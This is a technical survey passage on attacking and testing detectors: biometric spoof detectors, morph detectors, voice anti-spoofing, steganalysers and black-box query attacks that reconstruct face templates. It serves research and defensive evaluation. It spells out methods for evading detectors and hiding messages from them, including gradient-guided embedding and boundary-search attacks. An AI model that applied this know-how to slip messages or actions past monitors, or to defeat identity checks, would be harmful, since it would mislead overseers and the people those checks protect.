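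Real users cause many of the difficulties outside the laboratory. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial detectors on selfies that 634 paid volunteers took with three phone models. The vendors had set their detectors to reject about 1% of real users. To pass, a detector had to reject fewer than 3% of them on every phone model, counting any picture it failed to process as a rejection.

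| Conditions | Detectors that passed | Highest rejection rate on any phone |
|---|---|---|
| Office light, with staff guidance | 7 of 9 | 44% |
| Office light, with automatic capture | 4 of 9 | 39% |
| Low light, with staff guidance | 1 of 9 | 66% |

One detector rejected almost nobody in office light but 66% of iPhone users in low light. A statistical model fitted to all the results predicts that a typical detector's rejection rate would rise from 1.4% in office light to 2.8% with automatic capture and 5.4% in low light.

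The study included no attacks, so it measures robustness rather than security. But poor robustness can weaken security. A bank that receives complaints from customers in dark rooms may relax the detector's threshold, which lets more fakes through in every lighting condition. An attacker can also choose a dark room. A security test should therefore repeat the attacks in each lighting condition, at the threshold the bank will use.

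### Injection attacks

In an injection attack, the attacker gives the application a recorded or generated video instead of the camera's live output. A spoof detector looks for signs that a camera has filmed a mask, a screen or a sheet of paper. An injected video may contain no such signs, because the camera never filmed a physical fake. A remote identity service therefore also has to verify the video's source, for instance by checking that it came directly from the phone's camera.

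ISO/IEC 30107-3 does not cover injection attacks, so a low APCER under that standard is not evidence of security against them. A 2024 European technical specification, CEN/TS 18099, does cover them. Independent evidence on injection is still scarce compared with the evidence on masks and prints. Biometric Update reports that FaceTec, which sells face verification, completed assessments by the testing laboratory BixeLab for both presentation and injection attacks. Such tests are therefore available, but a vendor's announcement of success is weak evidence about attacks that the laboratory did not try.

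Buyers should ask how many injection attacks the laboratory attempted, of which kinds, and how many real users the system rejected at the same settings. The number of attempts matters because even if all of 150 attempts fail, the true success rate of those attacks could still be as high as about 2%, at 95% confidence.

### Photographs that match two people

Morphing software blends photographs of two people into one face. If an applicant submits the blended image and a passport office accepts it, both people can travel on the same genuine passport. Unlike in a presentation attack, each traveller shows a real, live face at the border.

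More accurate face matching has done little to stop matchers from accepting morphs. For example, if a matcher typically scores two photographs of the same person at 0.9 and photographs of strangers at 0.1, with a threshold of 0.5, a morph that scores 0.65 against each contributor passes for both. The matcher can get better at telling strangers apart and still accept the morph, because the morph contains features of both contributors. In a May 2026 update described in Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*, NIST found that leading companies' matchers made far fewer errors on ordinary photographs than they had seven years earlier, but were barely less vulnerable to morphs.

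NIST's ongoing evaluation, *FATE MORPH*, measures this vulnerability as the share of morphs that match both contributors, with the threshold set so that one in 10,000 ordinary impostors passes. For morph detectors, it reports the share of morphs missed (MACER) and the share of genuine photographs flagged (BSCER). These metrics follow ISO/IEC 20059, a standard for measuring resistance to morphing that had reached its final draft by June 2025.

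*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025) describes two kinds of morph detector. A single-image detector searches the suspect photograph alone for flaws left by the morphing software, such as odd skin texture or unnatural edges around the eyes. A differential detector compares the photograph with a trusted picture of the traveller, such as one taken at a border gate. It usually relies on identity features from face recognition, so it depends less on how the attacker made the morph.

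NIST gives the following detection rates for the best detectors. For the single-image kind, the false-alarm rate is 1%.

| Type of detector | Morphs detected |
|---|---|
| Single-image, familiar morphing software | Up to 100% |
| Single-image, unfamiliar morphing software | Can fall well below 40% |
| Differential, various morphing software | 72–90% |

The more dependable detector needs a trusted picture for comparison, so it is harder to use before a passport is issued, when detection is most useful. A passport office processing a first application has no such picture. A border gate has one, but it can act only after the office has issued the passport. For renewals, NIST suggests searching the photograph against the whole database, because a morph may produce high scores for more than one person.

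Staffing also limits how many flagged photographs an office can investigate. If an office receives 5,000 photographs a day and almost all are genuine, a false-alarm rate of 1% produces about 50 false alarms a day. At 0.3%, the rate NIST uses for its public ranking, there are about 15, but the stricter threshold misses more morphs. NIST's Mei Ngan has suggested running detectors in the background at first and investigating the flagged cases afterwards.

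Adding a morph detector to a border gate increases the number of travellers wrongly stopped. Ngan and Grother note that an agency might compensate by making the face matcher less strict, which would let in more ordinary impostors. As a defence, they prefer having the photograph taken under official control, so that applicants cannot submit a morph.

### Adversarial changes to faces and fingerprints

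A morph has to look like two people to a human officer as well as to a program, but an adversarial change may be almost invisible. If e(x) is the template that the extractor computes from image x, and t is the victim's stored template, the attacker looks for a small change δ that maximises

similarity(e(x + δ), t).

The attacker can calculate the change with gradients through the extractor, as in the attacks on detectors of generated images. To avoid recognition, for example a match on a watch list, the attacker minimises the similarity instead. The same method works against a spoof detector if the attacker maximises the detector's "live" score.

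Getting an adversarial change into a recognition system is often harder than calculating it. Injecting data preserves the exact pixel values, but a pattern worn on the face has to survive changes in light, distance and angle, as well as the camera's processing, so it usually needs to be larger and easier to see. Results for altered files therefore apply to attackers who can inject or upload data, and are weak evidence about attackers who have to stand in front of a guarded camera.

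LivDet2025 included its first adversarial test, on images of seven kinds of fake fingerprint from one scanner. The organisers used a surrogate detector to compute changes to the images, then tested the three competitors' programs on the altered images.

JIIOV's miss rate rose for four of the seven kinds, in one case from 31% to 78%. UNIFESP's miss rate fell for six, perhaps because its design differed too much from the surrogate for the attack to transfer. Dermalog's program could not process many of the altered images, up to 88% for one kind. The system treats such a failure as a rejection, so the attack backfired, although similar failures on real fingers would inconvenience users.

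For the remaining kind, all three programs had the same error rates before and after the attack, so the images may not have changed. Orrù and colleagues describe their attacks as relatively naive and expect better ones to do more damage. UNIFESP's result therefore shows that it resists attacks transferred from one surrogate, but a tester would need to attack UNIFESP's own features to find out whether it is secure.

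### Synthetic speech

A voice system has the same two parts, a speaker recogniser and a spoof detector. An attacker can play synthetic speech to a microphone or send it down a telephone line, and modern cloning software needs only a few seconds of the victim's speech. The main public evaluation is ASVspoof. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) describes its fifth edition, which drew entries from 53 teams.

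The speech came from almost 2,000 people who used their own recording equipment. The test for spoof detectors contained about 139,000 real recordings and 542,000 fakes from 16 kinds of attack, none of which appeared in the training data. Seven of the 16 included adversarial changes. Wang (2026) explains in a companion paper that the attack designers tuned their fakes against surrogate detectors to varying degrees.

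The main measure is a weighted cost. In the terms of ISO/IEC 30107-3, it is

cost = 1.90 × BPCER + APCER.

A detector that accepts every recording has a cost of 1. One that rejects 5% of real speech and accepts 10% of fakes has a cost of about 0.2. The organisers ranked the entries by minimum cost, which is the cost at the best threshold for the test data. They also calculated the cost at a threshold fixed in advance, which is closer to real use.

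This second calculation exposed a serious fault in the winning entry among teams allowed to use outside training data. In ASVspoof, higher scores mean "more likely real", and the fixed threshold of about −0.64 was meant for scores that are logarithms of likelihood ratios. The winner's scores were apparently probabilities between 0 and 1, all above the threshold, so the detector would have accepted every fake if a customer had installed it with that threshold. Converting each score y to log(y / (1 − y)) largely solved the problem without retraining the network.

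Malafide, an adversarial attack on spoof detectors, substantially increased the cost of most detectors built only with the competition's own data. Malacopula, which targets speaker recognisers, did less damage in that test. But it increased the typical cost of complete systems by more than 0.1, either alone or together with Malafide, so testing only the spoof detector would have underestimated Malacopula's effect.

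The best detectors in the unrestricted category used large speech models pretrained on other recordings. These models greatly reduced errors on all types of attack and narrowed the gap between adversarial and ordinary fakes. The hardest attack in this category was an ordinary voice-cloning system, with a cost of 0.33. An older system that joins fragments of recorded speech was the hardest attack in the restricted category but among the easiest in this one. The age of a faking method is therefore not a reliable guide to how hard its fakes are to detect.

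Complete systems were scored with

cost = 1.58 × genuine speakers rejected + 0.16 × ordinary impostors accepted + 0.84 × fakes accepted,

with each group expressed as a rate. The best unrestricted system reached 0.07, compared with 0.28 for the best restricted one. A cost of 0.07 could result, for instance, from rejecting 2% of genuine speakers and accepting 2% of ordinary impostors and 4% of fakes. This is encouraging, but the organisers fixed the attacks before the competition, so no attacker could study the winning system and adapt to it.

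Compression by the neural network Encodec caused more errors than the usual audio formats did, and narrow telephone bandwidth caused the next most. A call centre should therefore test with recordings that have passed through its own telephone system.

### Unfamiliar kinds of attack

A detector trained on real faces and printed photographs may learn to recognise the texture of paper. This is enough to separate its training examples, but it does not help against a mask. Adding more printed photographs would not solve the problem, because they do not show what a mask looks like.

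In the LivDet2025 competition, JIIOV's spoof detector missed about 7% of fakes made with the owner's cooperation, but 46–49% of those made by ScreenSpoof, which requires less cooperation. JIIOV had trained the detector on data from earlier competitions, so it missed this many even though the ScreenSpoof fakes may not have been entirely new to it. An attacker is more likely to have to work without the owner's help.

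An unfamiliar sensor can also make a detector reject real fingers. Dermalog's detector for fingerprints photographed with a phone was at least 95% accurate on three phone models represented in its training data. On a fourth, unfamiliar model, it missed almost no fakes but rejected 93% of real fingers. Testers should measure the effect of an unfamiliar sensor separately from the effect of an attack, as they should with new image generators.

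In a 2020 proposal, later revised as Khodabakhsh and Akhtar (2021), in *Unknown Presentation Attack Detection Against Rational Attackers*, the authors argued that detectors should be judged by their worst result over all kinds of attack. A rational attacker compares the expected payoff of each kind of fake i:

uᵢ = r(1 − pᵢ) − c_f pᵢ − cᵢ,

where r is the reward for success, pᵢ the probability of detection, c_f the cost of getting caught and cᵢ the cost of the fake. Suppose success is worth €1,000 and getting caught costs €200. A €10 fake that the system detects 99% of the time has an expected payoff of −€198. A €100 fake with a detection rate of 60% has one of €180, so the attacker uses the second. The average detection rate of the two fakes is irrelevant to that choice.

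The proposal simplifies this calculation with pessimistic assumptions. The defender chooses a detector first, and the attacker then learns its detection rate for every available fake, through trial and error or from other attackers. Every attacker can use the same fakes for free. The attacker therefore chooses the fake with the lowest detection rate, and the defender should make that lowest rate as high as possible. These assumptions suit an organised group that can attack a service repeatedly, but they exaggerate the danger from someone with one attempt and a small budget.

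Khodabakhsh and Akhtar combined two detectors. One is a classifier whose training gives extra weight to the attacks it finds hardest. The other learns only from real faces and flags anything unusual, so it has no particular kind of fake in mind. The combined probability of an attack is

p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂),

which is high if either detector is confident that the face is fake.

They tested the idea on 660 videos of real faces and 966 videos of 13 kinds of attack, including masks, make-up, prints and replays. They left one kind out of the training data at a time to imitate unknown attacks. The table gives the equal error rate for the worst of the 13 kinds. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where false alarms and missed detections are equally common.

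| Detector | Worst familiar kind | Worst unfamiliar kind |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method | 15.4% | 28.5% |
| Classifier weighted towards hard attacks | 9.7% | 33.5% |
| Detector trained only on real faces | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| Combination | 8.5% | 27.8% |

The combination clearly improved on earlier methods for familiar attacks. For unfamiliar ones, the difference between 27.8% and 28.5% is too small to mean much, especially since only 65 videos of real faces were left for testing. Four other earlier methods had worst-case rates of 44% to 72%, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of them did very well on other kinds of attack, so an average would have hidden the failure.

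The equal error rate also understates the errors to expect in practice, because it allows a different threshold for each kind of attack, while a real system has to choose one threshold in advance. When Khodabakhsh and Akhtar held one of the two error rates at 5%, the other reached 46% on the unfamiliar kind of attack that the combination handled worst. They considered the performance far from acceptable for real use, and they did not study attacks designed specifically against their detector.

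Adding five videos of the missing kind of attack to the training data cut the classifier's worst equal error rate from 33.5% to 18.3%. But an operator can only collect such videos after noticing the attack, and a fake that passes every check may leave no obvious sign of it.

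## Testing steganalysis

In forensics and biometrics, an attack succeeds if the signal gets past the detector. In steganography, the receiver must also be able to read the message, which limits the changes an attacker can make.

### Hiding a message at the lowest cost

Most current hiding schemes assign a cost to every change the sender could make. Changing a pixel in a clear sky is statistically conspicuous and costs a lot, whereas changing one in foliage costs little. The sender then looks for the changes that

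minimise D = Σ ρᵢ, while the image carries all m bits of the message,

where ρᵢ is the cost of changing pixel (or JPEG coefficient) i and the sum runs over the changed ones.

A code lets the sender choose which pixels to change. Suppose three pixels carry two bits. The first bit is 0 if the sum of the first and third pixel values is even, and 1 if it is odd. The second bit depends in the same way on the second and third pixels. The values 100, 121 and 90 therefore carry the bits 0 and 1. To send 1 and 1 instead, the sender could change the first pixel, which lies in the sky, where a change adds 5 to the distortion. The sender could also change both the second and third pixels, because the two changes cancel out in the second bit. These pixels lie in foliage, where each change adds only 1 to the distortion, so the sender chooses this option and transmits 100, 122 and 91.

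An ordinary adversarial perturbation would ruin this message. If the sender followed a detector's gradient after embedding and raised the third pixel to 92, both sums would become even and the receiver would read 0 and 0. The perturbation could also leave traces that other detectors recognise. (Some researchers use steganalysis to find adversarial examples for that reason.)

Real codes work on whole images. With an ideal code, a coefficient rises by 1 with the probability

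P(+1) = exp(−λρ⁺) / [1 + exp(−λρ⁺) + exp(−λρ⁻)],

where ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are the costs of raising and lowering it. The sender chooses λ so that all the changes together carry m bits. Many experiments draw random changes from this formula instead of embedding real messages, since the best practical codes come close to the ideal.

The security of such a scheme therefore depends mainly on its costs. Experts usually design the cost formula by hand or train a network to produce the costs. In *Defining Cost Function of Steganography with Large Language Models*, Wu and Wang (2025) had a language model write cost functions as short programs and kept those whose hidden messages a steganalyser was worst at detecting. They report that the best ones clearly outperformed existing designs.

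### Embedding that follows the gradient

Steganalysis networks are designed to detect very faint signals. *Deep Learning in steganography and steganalysis from 2015 to 2018* (Chaumont, 2019) reports that most networks of that period began with high-pass filters, which suppress the image content and keep the fine noise where the message is hidden. Attackers can use the gradients of these networks, as they can with other neural networks.

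Tang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *CNN Based Adversarial Embedding with Minimum Alteration for Image Steganography*, found a way to use the gradient without damaging the message. The sender has a copy of the analyst's network and processes each image as follows:

1. The sender computes the ordinary costs with J-UNIWARD, a standard cost function, and sets the adjustable share β to zero.
2. The sender divides the JPEG coefficients at random into a common group, which contains a share 1 − β of them, and an adjustable group, which contains the rest.
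3. The sender embeds a share 1 − β of the message in the common group at the ordinary costs.
4. The sender computes the gradient of the network's "stego" score for the partly embedded image. In the adjustable group, the sender halves the cost of each change that would lower the score and doubles the cost of the opposite change, then embeds the rest of the message there.
5. If the network now accepts the image as a cover, the sender transmits it. Otherwise the sender raises β by 0.1 and returns to step 2. If the network still flags the image at β = 1, the sender uses ordinary embedding.

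The receiver extracts the message in the usual way and does not need to know β or which coefficients were adjustable.

For example, suppose a coefficient has the value 5, a change in either direction costs 2, and λ is 1. The coefficient then has a 10.7% chance of rising to 6 and the same chance of falling to 4. If a rise would lower the stego score, its cost drops to 1 and the cost of a fall increases to 4. The chance of a rise is now 26.5%, and the chance of a fall is 1.3%. Any change is therefore nearly always in the direction that helps fool the network.

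The coefficient now changes 28% of the time instead of 21%, but carries slightly less information (0.93 bits instead of 0.96). The sender therefore has to make more changes to send the same message. This is one reason to keep the adjustable share small. Another is that a large share fits the image too closely to one network, which may make it easier for other networks to detect.

### Results on 500,000 images

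Tang and colleagues tested the method on 500,000 greyscale images of 256 by 256 pixels, saved at JPEG quality 75. They used half to train the target, a 20-layer network called Xu-CNN, and split the other half into 150,000 images for retraining and 100,000 for testing. In the main test, each message contained 0.4 bits per non-zero AC coefficient.

Xu-CNN missed 18.7% of ordinary stego images and 99.6% of adversarial ones. The second figure is less surprising given that the sender checks each image against the network before transmitting it. The remaining 0.4% are the images for which the procedure failed. Most images needed little adjustment. About 19% needed none, because the network already missed them, and another 58% needed an adjustable share of only 10% or 20%.

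The analyst can respond by retraining on adversarial images. The table gives the total error, which is the average of the two error rates. GFR and DCTR are steganalysers that use thousands of hand-designed measurements, and the sender targeted neither.

| Steganalyser | Ordinary embedding | Attack, before retraining | Attack, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu-CNN (target) | 18.7% | 58.5% | 25.8% |
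| GFR | 30.4% | 35.3% | 34.2% |
| DCTR | 36.3% | 38.1% | 37.9% |

*For ordinary embedding, the steganalysers trained on ordinary stego images from the same 150,000 photographs. That Xu-CNN's total error here equals its earlier missed-detection rate is a coincidence.*

Retraining removed most of the sender's advantage. The retrained Xu-CNN's error was 25.8%, close to its 25.3% error for ordinary embedding with 0.3 bits per coefficient, so the attack still let the sender hide a message a third longer at about the same risk of detection.

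GFR is weaker than Xu-CNN against ordinary embedding, but it missed only 38.9% of the adversarial images. Before retraining, an analyst who ran both would therefore have caught most of the messages that Xu-CNN missed. The attack still made both untargeted steganalysers slightly worse. Tang and colleagues suggest this is because fooling a strong network tends to preserve the statistics of the cover image. By GFR's measurements, adversarial images were about a fifth closer to covers than ordinary stego images were.

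The results also depended on how the sender chose the adjustable part of each image. When the adjustable share was 50% for every image, the original Xu-CNN missed 96.2% of the messages, but after retraining its total error was 18.7%, the same as for ordinary embedding. When the share was 30% and in the same positions in every image, the retrained network's error fell to 14.6%, so the attack made the messages easier to find than with ordinary embedding. Without retraining, both versions of the attack would have appeared highly successful.

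These error rates are useful for comparing methods, but they are too high for routine screening. The retrained network's false-alarm rate was 27.4%. If one image in 1,000 contained a message, only about one in 360 of the network's alarms would be correct.

### Five rounds of attack and retraining

Tang and colleagues repeated the contest for five rounds. From the second round on, the sender attacked a network trained on adversarial images of the kind made in the previous round, and the analyst then retrained on the new images.

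| Round | Messages missed before retraining | Total error after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 25.8% |
| 2 | 98.3% | 26.3% |
| 3 | 97.6% | 25.3% |
| 4 | 98.3% | 23.8% |
| 5 | 99.0% | 23.2% |

The side that moved last had a large advantage in every round. Even after training on earlier attacks, the network missed at least 97.6% of the messages in a new attack. But the sender made no lasting progress, since the error after retraining was slightly lower in the fifth round than in the first.

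In practice, a sender can adapt to a detector that the analyst rarely updates. An analyst who archives suspicious images can check them again later with a newer detector, when the sender can no longer change them. However, the experiment gives the analyst an advantage, because retraining used images made with the sender's exact method and against the same target network, both of which a real analyst might have to guess.

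### Preparing for several detectors

In those five rounds, the sender attacked only the newest network. Bernard, Bas and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Optimization of min max Steganographic Game*, let the sender simulate the whole contest in advance and keep every detector from it. The sender looks for the embedding method h that solves

min over h of max over f of accuracy(h, f),

where f is any detector the analyst might train. In other words, the sender wants the best possible detector to do as badly as possible.

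The calculation alternates between two steps. First, the sender chooses the stego version of each image whose highest score from any detector is lowest. If version A scores 0.10 and 0.90 with two detectors and version B scores 0.40 and 0.45, the sender chooses B, because the second detector would catch A. The sender then trains a new detector on the chosen images, adds it to the collection and repeats the process. (*CNN-based Steganalysis and Parametric Adversarial Embedding* (2019) instead analyses the choice of the adjustable share as a game with an equilibrium.)

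With 0.4 bits per non-zero AC coefficient at JPEG quality 75, keeping the old detectors raised the total error of the network XU-Net from 7.1% to 20.7% in eight rounds. At quality 95, the error rose from 23.4% to 49.2% in three rounds, which is close to guessing. The sender gained much more this way than by attacking only the newest detector, although the comparison with the earlier experiment is inexact because the test images differed.

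Bernard, Bas and colleagues (2022), in *Backpack*, found that stego images made with their previous method fooled the latest detector, but earlier detectors in the collection often recognised them. That method used the 2018 attack, which can target only one network at a time. Backpack instead adjusts the embedding costs by gradient descent against all the detectors together. Random changes of −1, 0 or +1 have no useful gradient, so Backpack uses a smooth approximation of them during this calculation.

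The next table shows total errors after seven rounds in which the sender prepared only for XU-Net detectors. SRNet is another neural network.

| Embedding | XU-Net | SRNet | DCTR | GFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (J-UNIWARD) | 7.5% | 6.0% | 16.2% | 10.0% |
| Min-max with the 2018 attack | 22.0% | 10.7% | 26.7% | 25.8% |
| Min-max with Backpack | 47.6% | 15.6% | 32.9% | 31.5% |

The messages were almost undetectable to XU-Net, but SRNet still judged about 84% of the images correctly, so testing only XU-Net would have been misleading. Min-max embedding protects the sender only to the extent that the simulated detectors resemble the analyst's. Bernard and colleagues also tested a version designed to evade three kinds of network, but by the third round it needed about 16 minutes per image on a powerful graphics processor.

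The file format can also limit what an attack achieves. When a program opens a JPEG saved at quality 100, it rounds the computed pixel values to whole numbers, and a hidden message changes the pattern of rounding errors. A detector that examines this pattern had an error rate of only 0.03% at 0.1 bits per non-zero AC coefficient, so Bernard and colleagues shortened the message to 0.01 bits per coefficient. Four rounds of Backpack then raised the detector's error rate from 6.0% to 36.4%, but the message was only a fortieth of the length used in the main test.

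### Attacking features that detectors share

A sender may not know which steganalyser the analyst uses. *Natias* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) assumes that different steganalysers rely on many of the same features, so it attacks features inside a surrogate network as well as the network's final decision.

Natias first measures how much each unit in one of the network's middle layers contributes to the decision. The stego signal is so faint that a single gradient captures this poorly, so Natias averages gradients over versions of the image ranging from one brightness level darker to one level brighter. It then calculates changes that weaken the units supporting a "stego" decision and strengthen those supporting "cover". The sender can use the result to adjust the embedding costs as before.

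Fan and colleagues used 20,000 greyscale images of 256 by 256 pixels, with messages of 0.1 to 0.4 bits per pixel. The table gives the steganalysers' accuracy (100% minus the total error) at 0.4 bits per pixel with the cost function S-UNIWARD. The attack targeted CovNet. SRM uses hand-designed measurements, and the other steganalysers are neural networks.

| Steganalyser | Accuracy under the 2018 attack | Accuracy with Natias added |
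|---|---|---|
| CovNet (target) | 48.5% | 46.9% |
| SRNet | 76.4% | 72.9% |
| SiaStegNet | 77.1% | 74.3% |
| LWENet | 79.4% | 76.6% |
| SRM | 69.3% | 65.3% |

Natias reduced the accuracy of the four untargeted steganalysers by an average of 3.3 percentage points, but they still performed much better than guessing. At 0.1 bits per pixel, the average reduction was less than one point for every target and cost function tested. Fan and colleagues suggest that such short messages require too few changes to disrupt the shared features.

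The choice of underlying attack can matter more than adding Natias. In one alternative attack, the sender makes several stego versions of an image with the same message, keeps those that fool the target, and sends the one whose fine noise is closest to the cover's. Without Natias, this attack reduced the average accuracy of the untargeted steganalysers from 75.5% to 69.6% in the setting shown in the table. After retraining, however, CovNet detected these images with about 82% accuracy, or 81% when the sender added Natias. Better transfer therefore helps a sender mainly before the analyst has examples of the attack.

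### Hiding whole pictures

The results so far concern small messages of at most 0.5 bits per non-zero AC coefficient or 0.4 bits per pixel. An uncompressed colour picture contains 24 bits per pixel, so hiding one picture inside another means embedding a much larger message, even if the receiver recovers only an approximate copy.

*Stego Battlefield* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) is a benchmark that tested eight detectors against seven methods that hide whole pictures and five that hide text. The text results are for smaller messages. A sentence may take thousands of bits, while a payload of 0.4 bits per pixel is about 26,000 bits in an image of 256 by 256 pixels.

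Seven of the detectors are neural networks, and the eighth combines hand-designed measurements with a classifier. The benchmark reports their F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged images that are stego images with the share of stego images that are flagged. A detector scores 1 only if it makes no errors.

When the training and test images came from the same hiding method and image collection, the two best networks had average F1 scores of at least 0.98 for hidden pictures and about 0.97 for hidden text. Good visual quality did not prevent detection. DeepMIH, which hides whole pictures, changed the covers very little (PSNR of 44 dB), but one network still detected it with an F1 of 0.997.

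Detection often collapsed when the conditions changed:

- **New cover images:** For one picture-hiding method, four networks fell from F1 scores of 0.97–0.99 to 0.01–0.03 when the covers came from another collection. Detection of two other methods remained nearly perfect for most networks.
- **New hiding method:** A network trained on one picture-hiding method had an F1 of 0.98 on that method, but 0.06 or less on three others.
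- **New kind of message:** Detectors trained on hidden pictures and tested on hidden text, or the reverse, had average F1 scores of only 0.10–0.30.

An F1 near zero means the detector misses almost every stego image at its current threshold. Its scores may still separate stego images from covers, in which case a new threshold might help. The AUC measures this separation, so a tester should check it before concluding that the detector has learned nothing useful about the new source.

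New covers affected the hiding methods less. DeepMIH recovered hidden pictures at about 47 dB whether or not the covers came from its training collection. Text recovery was less robust. The most reliable text method recovered 98% of familiar messages exactly, but only 38% of those from a different collection.

Sun and colleagues describe this as unequal transfer between attack and defence, but the two sides are measured differently. A hiding method transfers if the images still look good and the receiver can still recover the message, while a detector transfers if it recognises unfamiliar stego images. In *Natias*, by contrast, transfer means that changes designed to fool one detector also fool another. The benchmark does not include an attacker who studies a particular detector and adapts to it, so its high F1 scores are weak evidence of security against gradient-based embedding.

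In the benchmark, training a detector took at most half an hour, while training DeepMIH took 153 hours. A defender's effort is likely to matter more in obtaining examples of the covers and hiding methods that senders will use, which is harder than training.

Platforms can also destroy a hidden picture without detecting it. Sun and colleagues uploaded ten DeepMIH images to each of three social networks. The hidden pictures survived on X and Instagram, but Facebook's compression made them unrecoverable. A sender may be able to prevent this loss by simulating the platform's compression while training the hiding method.

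## Attacks without access to the detector's internals

Most people who want to fool a commercial detector have never seen its code. They can send it many signals and study its outputs, or they can develop the attack on a surrogate, a substitute model they have access to. The operator can monitor and limit queries to the detector. A surrogate attack may need no queries, but it fails if the surrogate differs too much from the target.

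### What a detector's answers reveal

Suppose a detector computes the score 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ and flags a signal when the score exceeds 2. The signal (4, 3) scores 2.4 + 2.4 = 4.8, so an attacker has to lower the score by 2.8. Because the weight vector (0.6, 0.8) has length 1, the smallest change that reaches the threshold has length 2.8 and points in the opposite direction to that vector. It moves the signal to (2.32, 0.76).

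An attacker who can see a linear detector's scores can find its two weights with three queries. The signal (4, 3) scores 4.8. Changing it to (5, 3) raises the score by 0.6, to 5.4, and changing it to (4, 4) raises the score by 0.8, to 5.6, so the weights are 0.6 and 0.8.

An attacker who sees only "accept" or "reject" learns nothing from such small steps, because the detector rejects all three signals. The attacker has to find the boundary where the answer changes. Lowering only the first value changes the answer after 4.67 units, and lowering only the second changes it after 3.5. These distances are inversely proportional to the weights, so the weights are in the ratio 1/4.67 to 1/3.5, or 3 to 4, which gives the direction of the shortest route to the boundary.

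The attacker finds each boundary point by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. Ten queries are enough to locate the point to within 0.01 in an interval 8 units long. For a linear detector of signals with d values, the attack takes about d + 1 queries if the detector returns scores and about P × d if it returns only decisions, where P is the number of queries per boundary point. A greyscale image of 128 by 128 pixels has 16,384 values, so the attack would take about 16,000 queries with scores, or 164,000 without them if P = 10.

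Most real boundaries are curved, so these measurements hold only near the point where the attacker made them. The Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack, from watermarking research, therefore measures the boundary's curvature as well as its slope. The attacker needs only yes-or-no answers from the detector and doesn't have to know how it works.

### The same attack in several fields

Watermarking researchers described attacks that need no access to the detector's internals in the late 1990s. A media player that checks for a copyright mark outputs "marked" or "unmarked", and a pirate can use those outputs to erase the mark while keeping the picture intact. In biometrics, Soutar proposed hill climbing in 2002, in which the attacker makes small changes to an artificial template and keeps those that improve the match score. In 2005 Lowd and Meek published a way to probe spam filters with a limited number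 of queries. Researchers who study classifiers now call an attack score-based if it uses the classifier's scores and decision-based if it uses only the final decisions.

The fields had little contact with one another. Barni (2012), in *Adversary-aware signal processing*, compared these attacks and said he was surprised to learn that adversarial machine learning had existed as a field since about 2004. Barni and Perez Gonzalez (2013), in *Coping with the enemy*, treated sensitivity attacks and hill climbing as ways to flip a binary decision as efficiently as possible.

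Barni also noted that a pirate has to preserve the picture, whereas an impostor can submit any template that the matcher accepts, however odd. He considered such attacks on biometric systems impossible if the system hides its scores. A random template is usually so far from the right one that the matcher returns only rejections, which don't show the attacker whether a change has brought the template closer.

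### Reconstructing a face template

An attacker can get around this problem by using the matcher's false match rate. If the matcher accepts one impostor in 1,000, an attacker who tries about 1,000 different faces can expect one to be accepted, and can start the search for the boundary from that face.

Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026), in *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results*, used this idea against face templates of 512 numbers. When a matcher measures the distance between templates, the templates it accepts for one user fill a sphere with that user's template at the centre. The attacker moves from the accepted template in a random direction until the matcher rejects the result, then halves the interval to find the surface. After 513 surface points, a system of linear equations gives the centre. The expected number of attempts is

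1/FMR + P(d + 1),

where FMR is the false match rate. With P = 20, this is 10,360 attempts at a rate of 1% and 11,260 at 0.1%.

With the matcher's scores, 513 attempts were enough to copy a template almost exactly. After 4,000 attempts, hill climbing produced templates that were close enough for the matcher to accept but still far from exact.

Encrypting the stored templates does not prevent the attack, because the attacker uses only the system's answers. Rahimi and colleagues also turned templates recovered from yes-or-no answers into pictures of faces. The system under attack accepted at least 99% of these pictures when it had enrolled the same photograph. A system that used a different feature extractor and had enrolled a different photograph of the person accepted 34–80%, so the pictures can also be used to attack other services.

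The same researchers later reduced the number of attempts by using knowledge of what real faces look like (Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman, 2026, *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?*).

| Answers | Method | Attempts for a nearly exact template |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | Random questions and equations | More than 500 |
| Scores | Random questions and a face generator | About 90 |
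| Scores | Questions chosen from the main differences between real faces | About 50 |
| Yes or no | Boundary search and equations | More than 10,000 |
| Yes or no | Boundary search and a face generator | About 2,000 |

The number of queries therefore depends more on how many of the 512 dimensions vary between real faces than on the total number of dimensions. Both papers assume an attacker who has the system's feature extractor and can submit templates directly, for example by controlling the sensor.

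### A hundred scores at a strict threshold

An attacker who can submit only photographs has to make less precise queries. Even so, the number of score queries per target in published attacks of this kind on face recognition has fallen from 50,000 to 100. In *Breaking High Confidence*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026) achieved a 92.8% success rate against Amazon Rekognition with 100 queries. They used a confidence threshold of 99, which Amazon recommends for law enforcement.

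Each score measures how similar the target is to one known face. The attackers use their own face recognition model as a surrogate and combine the scores to estimate the target's template, then generate a matching picture. An earlier version of this method worked at moderate thresholds but almost never at strict ones. In a test on an open-source system, only about 0.2% of its pictures passed a threshold that admits one impostor in a million.

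Kim and colleagues traced the failures to three errors. The surrogate measures similarity slightly differently from the target, 100 queries cover only part of the space of templates, and the generated image does not match the estimated template exactly. Reducing all three errors raised the success rate on open-source systems to 33–89% at the strict threshold.

A stricter threshold therefore offers little protection if the system also reports precise scores. However, the experiments tested only matchers, and a bank would normally also have a spoof detector.

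### What a surrogate must share with its target

To build a surrogate, an attacker has to guess the target's features, architecture and training data. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) measured how much each guess matters. They trained 60 detectors, one for each combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training images. For each detector, they altered 2,000 fake images to fool it, changing pixels by at most eight brightness levels, and then tested the altered images on the other 59.

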